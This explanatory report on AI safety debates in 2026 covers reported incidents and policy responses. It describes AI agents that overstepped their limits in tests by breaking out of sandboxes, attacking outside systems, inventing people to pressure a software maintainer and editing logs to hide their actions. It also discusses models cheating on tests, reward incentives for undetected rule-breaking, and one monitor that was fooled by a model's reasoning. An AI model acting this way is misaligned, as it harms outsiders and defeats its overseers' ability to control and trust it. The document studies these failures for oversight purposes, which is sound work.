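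Much legislation does not require this choice, and Narayanan and Kapoor support measures such as incident reporting that help in either future. *Radical Optionality* similarly recommends building institutions that can respond to many different outcomes, on the grounds that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years and its effects are deeply uncertain. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brian Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

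There is no such common ground on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage the release of these models to spread power and strengthen defence, though they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They reject a compromise between the two worldviews because a measure that protects against one danger may worsen the other. But they want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

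A legislature could put that readiness into law by deciding in advance what evidence would bring stricter rules into force, such as an independent finding that AI systems can do most AI research without human help. Such a law would restrict little if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of change. If AI Futures is right, a legislature that waited for that evidence before drafting the law might not have time to pass it.

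## How researchers read the 2026 incidents of AI agents leaving their test environments

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed that AI agents had acted against real outsiders during tests. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a long task by itself. Researchers had argued about hypothetical systems for three years, and now they had the same reports to read. LeCun and Aidan Gomez concluded that the test environments were badly built, while Bengio blamed the way companies train their models.

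### What the agents did

OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July, reporting that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating before the attack, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter. Outside researchers then found a milder case that had begun earlier. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that OpenAI agents that were supposed to read the internet but not write on it left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, which they used to pool answers and share ways round their restrictions.

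Anthropic reported three cases of its own on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and urged other laboratories to check their records. It later found a fourth, from January. In all four, testers had asked a Claude model to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a partner had mistakenly left the connection open, and the models got into real systems.

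AISI ran a similar exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

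On the day AISI published, OpenAI disclosed another case, which its testing partner Irregular had found. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the models had broken into a real website with the same name as their fictional target. The table shows how much access the testers meant to give the models in each case.

| Case | Intended internet access | How the agents reached outsiders |
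|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Isolated environment | They broke out |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Reading only | They found a way to write |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | None | The testers connected them by mistake |
| Anthropic, four cases | None | A partner connected them by mistake |
| AISI | Open | AISI had allowed access on purpose |

Anthropic changed its view of what caused its incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the targets as simulated. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both poor security and the models' alignment. In its full assessment in September, Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote when making claims about what Claude believed. It now found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured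 carrying on, and had taken harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

Sceptics can cite the same assessment. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no attempt to conceal what the models had done. It also thought the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned.

### Bad containment or bad training

LeCun was the bluntest critic of the test environments. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He called the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to hold the agents, "leaky and horribly designed", and the incidents "totally preventable". This fits his wider view that people can build AI systems safely with ordinary engineering.

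Gomez, the head of Cohere, had said something similar on a CNBC podcast on 1 September. According to Dong Jing's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?"), Gomez attributed the breakouts to weak containment, not to any inner drive towards autonomy. But he also called these models the most powerful cyberweapons ever made.

Bengio argues in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that the agents misbehaved when they had the opportunity because of two stages in their training. First, a model learns to imitate human writing, much of it by people pursuing goals. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers, completed tasks and behaviour that human raters approve of. But raters can be deceived, so a model can also earn approval by hiding what it did. Dong reports Bengio's warning that attempts to correct misalignment may only conceal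 it, by selecting systems that cheat without being caught.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives behind this argument. In simple terms, let g be the extra reward an agent gets by breaking a safety rule, d the chance that a monitor notices, and f the penalty if it does. Training then favours breaking the rule whenever

g > d × f.

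Suppose an agent gains 10 points by breaking the rule and loses 100 if it is caught. If a monitor catches 20% of violations, the average penalty is 20 points, so the agent scores higher by obeying. If the agent learns to avoid notice and the monitor catches only 5%, the average penalty falls to 5 points and the agent scores higher by breaking the rule. More training can therefore make an agent less safe, even with the same rule and penalty.

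A developer could raise the penalty for cheating, but that also increases the benefit of avoiding detection. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, shows with a similar model that removing the reward for cheating works better, because it takes away the benefit of both open and hidden cheating. This is hard in practice, since developers first have to notice that a task rewards cheating.

Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, argues that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures more important issues, much as Gebru and her colleagues had said of "digital minds". Bengio anticipated this objection. He uses "seek" and "try" as shorthand, as people do when they say that a plant seeks sunlight. He holds developers accountable for the training they chose, and LeCun also blames the companies.

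### What the later evidence supports

If containment was the whole problem, closing the environments should stop the incidents, and the agents should have had no aims of their own. Anthropic accepts that closing its environments would have stopped its own incidents, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that both companies' models seemed focused on their assigned tests. On both points, the evidence so far supports LeCun and Gomez.

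LeCun's phrase "horribly designed" fits AISI's case better than his word "leaky", since AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the internet. AISI admits that its monitoring was inadequate, that some instructions wrongly implied the exercise had no permitted solution, and that nobody had told the agents to leave strangers alone. But it notes that some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

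LeCun's claim that the agents did "exactly" what people asked is harder to defend. The testers asked for a hidden piece of data from a practice network, not an attack on a stranger's software. An agent that launches one anyway is misaligned, like the model in the first section that deletes failing tests. LeCun may mean only that the agents had no goals of their own, but Bengio's explanation doesn't require such goals, just a system that pursues its task too single-mindedly.

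One way to test LeCun's claim is to make the limits clearer and see whether the agents stop breaking them. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) supports it. Seven models worked on programming tasks in which a test contradicted the specification, and five of them cheated in 88% of the relevant episodes. When the researchers added one sentence saying which should take priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes, and in 279 of them the agent reported the conflict.

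AISI got a much less reassuring result when it replayed its own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. During long tasks, the software condenses earlier work into a summary. The researchers added facts to this summary which said or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue in a simulation that could harm nobody.

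When asked separately after about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, correctly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 additions. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

This is strong evidence that ignorance does not fully explain the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model would ignore its users, because the instruction appeared in a summary of past work, not in the user's own message. Most samples obeyed the instruction, which fits the result of the programming experiment. The replay was also a simulation, so any claim by the model to be in one was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, partly because some models make the same claim even when real customers are using them.

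Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked even in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it had clues that nobody had authorised the attack. It is therefore fairly accurate to say that Mythos 5 ignores evidence, but too sweeping to say so of the agents in general.

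The evidence for Bengio's explanation is also mixed. He expects training for reward to increase violations that earn reward, and *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports an experiment in which it did. After training, a model completed more genuine work but also used resources without permission far more often when doing so earned more reward. It also committed violations on some tasks where it had committed none before training.

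Anthropic looked for the same pattern in its own training and did not find it. Biased reasoning appeared in some training records but did not become more common as training went on, and the company could not identify a single root cause. Additional alignment training reduced it on a separate test. These findings count against a simple version of Bengio's account, in which more reinforcement learning always makes such faults worse. But Anthropic was investigating itself, and biased reasoning is only one of the faults Bengio wants to explain.

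Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases. In AISI's incident, however, when someone publicly challenged the agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic also found that one kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the surroundings were simulated. Bengio fears this sort of failure. Nobody has shown that training selected for reasoning that gets past monitors, but if it did, monitors of this kind would catch less and less.

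Bengio predicts that such behaviour could become more severe as models become more capable, unless developers change how they train them. In early results, however, newer models behaved this way less often. In Anthropic's reconstruction of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In AISI's replay, the still newer Opus 5.5 did not attack.

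These improvements may be partly illusory. Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5 may have done better partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. Baum expects trained agents to follow safety rules where they recognise alignment training and break them elsewhere. But attributing every good result to test awareness would make Bengio's theory impossible to refute by testing. Records of what agents do in ordinary work would be better evidence, but the companies hold most of them.

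The two diagnoses are compatible. Weak containment explains how the agents could reach outsiders, and training may explain why they attacked once they could. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), AISI accepts both points. It wants test environments that prevent harm however a model behaves, and it also wants models that respect limits. LeCun and Bengio still disagree about whether engineers will be able to contain agents that are much better at finding ways out. A few incidents in 2026 cannot settle that, and they are even weaker evidence about extinction, since AISI's agents failed to get past one careful maintainer.

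The incidents weaken LeCun's old argument for regulating products and leaving research alone, because the agents reached real people during tests, in some cases before the models had any customers. His own diagnosis gives legislators a reason to act earlier, since a law can require a secure test environment much more easily than a well-behaved model. The incidents also raise a problem for supporters of compulsory testing. AISI's incident happened in a government laboratory whose staff had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, so a law that requires more such tests should also regulate the testers.

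### The containment letter of October 2026

On 13 October more than 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, published a letter asking for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems and to record containment failures. They wanted developers to report every such security incident and the body to eventually publish the reports. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) quoted a signatory, University of Toronto professor David Lie. He said the drafters were worried about models breaking containment during tests and had talked to people "across both the AI and security communities" before writing the letter.

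The two groups had good reason to work together, because security researchers know how to isolate hostile software and share reports of flaws without helping attackers, while AI researchers can investigate why a model tries to get out at all. The letter called for more work on both containment and AI safety, so its signatories did not have to choose between LeCun's explanation and Bengio's.

The signatories also did not have to agree about extinction. The letter warned that incidents would become "far more damaging" to critical infrastructure, and an extinction sceptic can share that worry. Incident records would be useful whether the cause was bad sandboxes or training, because they would show engineers how earlier sandboxes failed and whether agents are getting worse. The letter does not show how many of its signatories doubt extinction, and a sceptic might still prefer a national office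 to an international regulator. But reporting is easier to agree on than the cause of the incidents. LeCun still blamed the sandboxes alone in his interview, three weeks after Anthropic had withdrawn its July explanation.

The AI Incident Database already provides a public record, and its *Incident 1633* covers the AISI case, but it can include only what somebody has made public. According to Moody, OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki posts for months before outsiders found them. Afterwards, OpenAI said it was working on rules for when to share such incidents. The letter asked for more than California's SB 53 requires, including publication of the reports and a body that would cover developers in every country. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had recently suggested a similar idea.

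A reporting duty would not reveal incidents that a company has failed to notice. Anthropic's January case went undetected until August, and the company found no others as serious in a later search of about 481 million records. Legislators would also have to define a containment failure carefully. AISI insists that its agents never escaped their sandbox, because it had given them the internet access they used. A duty to report only escapes could therefore fail to cover an agent that invented several people to deceive a stranger.

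## The 2026 call from inside the laboratories to slow down

While researchers argued about the summer's incidents, people who build frontier models began to ask for ways to slow their own work. More than a thousand employees signed a joint statement in July 2026. Within seven weeks, OpenAI's chief scientist had called for slowdowns, an Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a plan. Until then, the dispute had mostly been about whether governments should act on catastrophic risk at all. Now people who agreed that governments should act also argued about who should set the pace, who should inspect the companies, and whether a slowdown could work without China.

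### The July statement

The idea had been spreading among the companies since June. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, wanted an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed. Anthropic had made a similar statement the week before.

On 28 July employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version listed 1,171 signatories, and Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 the next day. The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

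Their reasoning starts from the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. If AI systems do the work of improving AI, capabilities could grow faster than people can understand or control them. Governments and companies might then need extra time to strengthen security and oversight. But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the means to coordinate a slowdown.

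Suppose two companies under this pressure each gain 3 points if both slow down, and 2 if both race, because racing makes a disaster more likely. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets 1. Whatever the other does, each company gains more by racing, so both race and end up with 2. Suppose they instead agree to slow down, and let d be the chance that inspectors catch a company breaking the agreement and f the penalty in points. If one company keeps the agreement, the other can expect 3 points for keeping it and 4 − d × f for breaking it, so it does better by keeping it if d × f is greater than 1. If inspectors can't detect cheating, d is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter it.

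The example assumes that both companies prefer slowing down together to racing. A company whose leaders think catastrophe is impossible would not have that preference, and only a law could make it slow down. It would also be difficult to detect whether a company had slowed down, because inspectors can see a data centre, but the same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and run AI research in the afternoon.

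Unlike those who signed the 2023 letter, the July signatories did not ask for a pause. Their statement sets no start date or length for a slowdown and no test for when one should begin. Someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be necessary could sign it. Some signatories wanted much more. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that people had to coordinate to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

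The seniority of the signatories was new. They included Pachocki, Amodei and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. No leader from Meta had signed the extinction statement of 2023, when LeCun was the company's chief AI scientist. Chris Olah and Jan Leike had also signed the 2024 employee letter supporting SB 1047, when many of their fellow signatories were contradicting their employers. This time senior managers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta signed too. Their signatures did not commit the companies to anything. Employees who disagreed had no reason to sign, so the list shows that some leaders of these companies shared the concern, but not how many of their staff do.

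### Pachocki's essay and Coxon's resignation

Pachocki went further on 6 September, writing in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

His most specific worry was about monitoring. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. During training the company tries to reward only the result, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers often have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their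 own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down.

This gives a slowdown a practical purpose. Developers could hold back a new model until they had found a way to monitor it, and inspectors could ask for evidence that they had. Pachocki wanted to turn the companies' own safety policies into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Such limits would be stricter than California's SB 53, which lets each developer write its own framework.

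Pachocki's own company was still moving fast. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In another post on the same day, OpenAI said that its researchers got 3.1 days of machine work for each day they worked themselves. Pachocki wrote that the company was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He also thought the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other people's AI. This is the situation the July signatories described, in which each company keeps going because the others do, though a critic could also call it hypocritical.

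Two days after the essay, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reported that he had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), he expected superhuman systems that could soon "hack anything" and gain real power and resources.

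His announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Ng had argued in 2023 that companies exaggerated the danger to win rules that would protect them. Coxon's case doesn't fit that theory well, because he gave up money to issue his warning. That is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the future.

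### Amodei's two essays

Amodei published his plan on 12 September. In June 2024 he had called the regulation in SB 1047 premature. Two years later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm that OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought the agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They did little damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds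 of billions of dollars of damage.

That would be hundreds of times the damage threshold in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but people who doubt that AI will cause extinction could still share this fear. The forecast assumes that agents keep misbehaving as they become more capable. Newer models attacked less often in replays of the summer's incidents, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

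Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. LeCun made a similar point in 2023, when he said nobody could have designed seatbelts before cars existed. Amodei believes researchers now have the right models to study, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

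His plan had three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they could examine the training process as well as finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, for which they would need government support because competition law often forbids rivals to agree to hold back. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its competitors did. Amodei stressed that training and technical progress would continue.

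On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The law would let the government block risky training. He continued to oppose a general pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable".

The speed limit is the most original part. Amodei wanted to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He did not want to stop companies from using AI to filter data and make their chips work more efficiently, as they have for years. He proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government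 agency could extend the period.

A waiting period is easier to check than a limit on how fast capabilities grow, because inspectors mainly need dates and a record of how the developer uses the model. But they would have to decide when a model is capable enough for the waiting period to begin, and a developer might avoid the rule by making many small improvements. Inspectors would also have to distinguish capability research from safety research. Pachocki wrote that progress in the two had been "very intertwined". Training on human feedback, for instance, is an alignment method that was also essential to the first AI assistants.

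Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said that no safety incident caused the delay, and that the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

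### Who should inspect the companies?

Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei's September essay, The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it. A few days later Altman said that OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google, according to Gonzalez's (2026) *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*. LeCun and Ng dismissed the warnings, and Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker Nvidia, called for acceleration, as Abril (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO renews call for AI slowdown as Nvidia’s urges acceleration*.

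Other critics accepted that AI needed oversight but did not trust the companies to arrange it. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) replied that bank supervisors have influence because the law puts them there and backs them with heavy fines. He thought Anthropic's arrangement looked more like the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its accountants, Arthur Andersen.

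Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earned a fifth of that, $80,000, might soon apply for a job at the company. If Anthropic's own investors paid a competitive salary instead, the evaluator would hardly be independent. Government inspectors can be tempted by higher pay too, since bank supervisors can leave for better-paid jobs at banks. A law would not close the pay gap, but it would stop a company from ending an inspection it disliked.

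Karpf quoted the blogger SE Gyges, who wrote that METR, the non-profit that Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, had "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they examine and should not depend on it financially. Those rules cover financial ties but not Gyges's main worry, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it.

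Three weeks later, METR published its first findings under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information to cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster.

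Anthropic's reason is plausible, since publishing methods for faster progress would work against slowing the industry down. METR was also free to state its main conclusions and say where it had relied on withheld evidence. But other researchers cannot check those conclusions, and METR admitted that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government regulator with a right to see all the evidence could check it without publishing it.

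Evaluators have proposed conditions of their own. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that inspections might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants evaluators to check a developer's specific safety claims. If a company claimed that its monitors would catch an agent trying to copy itself, the evaluators would try to disprove this and publish the result. The result would be more useful than a general assurance that a model is safe, because readers would know what had failed.

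OpenAI's arrangements were more limited than Anthropic's. Altman had promised on 12 September to match the offer of employee-level access, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies had pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Voluntary promises can be weakened this quickly, which strengthens the case for compulsory inspection.

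### Competition and open models

Karpf believed Amodei was sincere, but noticed that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and was already doing much of what it wanted the law to require of its rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar complaint about the November plan. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called it "regulatory capture".

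The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and resident evaluators cost money, and a rich company can afford them more easily than a new one. But the waiting period would mostly restrict whoever had the most capable model, while smaller companies could keep developing theirs and catch up. A market leader would be unlikely to want that if its only aim were to keep competitors out.

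Developers of open-weight models have a different reason to worry. A company that keeps its model private can stop its own researchers from using it for 60 days, but a developer that has published its weights cannot stop others from using the model for AI research immediately. To comply fully, the developer might have to delay publication until the waiting period ended. The burden would be modest if regulators kept the period short and applied it only at the frontier, but Amodei's agency could extend the period substantially.

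### How long a slowdown, and should one company go first?

Some researchers thought the plan was much too weak. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's September proposal to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he should stop. After reading the second essay, he changed the driver's reduced speed from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

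He supposed that AI would pass beyond human control after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days, the length Amodei's company adopted, would then delay that point by 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the whole industry would delay it by 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. By Amodei's own standard, then, his company's wait is far too short. All these delays are probably overestimates, because they assume no progress during a wait, when researchers could continue to work with older models.

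Amodei said that even a limited delay would keep a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic might extend the delay. The obvious explanation for choosing 14 days is competition, since a company that waited three months while OpenAI didn't wait at all could lose its lead.

Häggström rejects that excuse. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent that, whatever its rivals do. People in this debate call the policy SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander wrote against it in November. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in its favour.

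Häggström's moral principle is hard to reject if stopping would delay the catastrophe, but whether it would depends on what others do. If a rival would build the same system a month later, Anthropic would give the world an extra month by stopping, and might also influence governments and other companies by its example. That influence might be large, because a leading laboratory that shut down its research would be much harder to ignore than an essay.

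Amodei relies instead on the example of a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts careful practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and that its idea of the "top" is "woefully inadequate". He points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still influence others. This is a strong objection to racing for the lead, but it does not show that Anthropic would have the same influence if it stopped altogether.

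### Whether a slowdown works without China

China matters more the longer a slowdown lasts. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) praised Trump's instincts on the subject. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

If American companies were eight months ahead and Chinese developers kept up their pace, waits totaling 84 days would cut the lead to about five months, and waits totaling a year would put the American companies behind. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that publicly available models are at most months behind the best, which suggests that the United States could adopt Anthropic's short waits on its own and stay ahead, but not a series of 90-day ones. This calculation may be too pessimistic, because followers learn from the leader's discoveries and might also slow down if the leader did.

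Amodei would protect the United States' lead by keeping advanced chips out of China. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills to tighten control of the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that export controls do much to stop the spread of capabilities. If they are right, a long slowdown would need China's agreement.

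Altman called for an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Both governments have a reason to want one, since an AI system that nobody could control would threaten them both. They are in the same position as the two companies in the earlier example, except that no court could fine a government that broke the agreement, so each would have to detect cheating by the other and threaten to speed up again in response. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. That could help in an emergency, but it would not show either side how fast the other was developing AI.

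### The federal proposals

Hashim and colleagues compared the three main proposals to regulate frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force. The table compares them with the Anthropic draft that Politico published on 16 October and Amodei's outline of 30 November.

| Proposal | Who examines the models | Power to stop a model | Other main features |
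|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan, revised) | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developer needs approval before release | |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government can block dangerous models | Liability for models' unintended actions; limits on growth in capabilities |
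| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators who need no licence | Government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some state laws |
| Amodei's outline | Auditors, and evaluators inside companies | Government can block risky training | Wait of 60 to 90 days; states free to go further in most areas |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing Karpf's concern, because its evaluators would work for the government and a company could not send them away. They would still need the skill to work safely, as the UK institute's incident showed.

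Amodei's outline also differs from Anthropic's draft, whose wording on state laws the company had promised to rewrite. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with every AI regulation. Mowshowitz strongly agreed on both points, though he had criticised much else in the essay.

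Other researchers and engineers have taken positions that fit some of these proposals better than others. Pachocki names no bill in his essay, but his mandatory safety bars would require more than the revised FRONTIER Act, which has no binding federal standards. Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind and Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI wanted the much stricter ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar proposed. Amodei's outline is closest to the SAFE AI Act, since both would put evaluators inside the companies and limit the pace of development. But most of that bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and Amodei warned in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

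## Four researchers over time: LeCun, Ng, Hinton and Bengio

When AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, LeCun and Ng dismissed the idea. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports that Hinton thought it better than nothing but not good enough. Anyone who had followed the arguments of 2023 could have predicted all three reactions. Ng and LeCun have said much the same thing for years, while Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds about the danger in 2023. Since then none of the four has moved far on the main question, though some of their forecasts and proposals have changed.

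### Andrew Ng

In 2015, while chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He claimed that the problem was too remote to work on, not that it could never arise. Shortly after the extinction statement of May 2023, he wrote on Twitter that he did not share his colleagues' concern. Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’* quotes him as saying, "I don't get it."

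Ng gave his reasons to a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he recommended estimating a catastrophe's probability by listing the steps that lead to it, guessing the chance of each and multiplying those chances together. He tried this for human extinction over the next 100 years.

| Step | Ng's estimate |
|---|---|
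| A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Below 0.1% |
| Other leading AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it | Below 1% |
| The system gains the ability to kill everyone | Below 1% |

The product is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10 million. At that rate, AI would cause human extinction about once in a billion years. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but he believed the risk was "vanishingly small".

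The method is reasonable, and it lets critics see which step to dispute. But the answer depends entirely on three guesses. If each step were ten times as likely, the risk would be a thousand times as high, or one in 10,000. To reach 10%, each step would need a probability of about 46%. The calculation also covers only one route to extinction, so a full estimate would have to add the others. The second step assumes that AI systems will police one another, which they might fail to do if similar training gave them similar faults.

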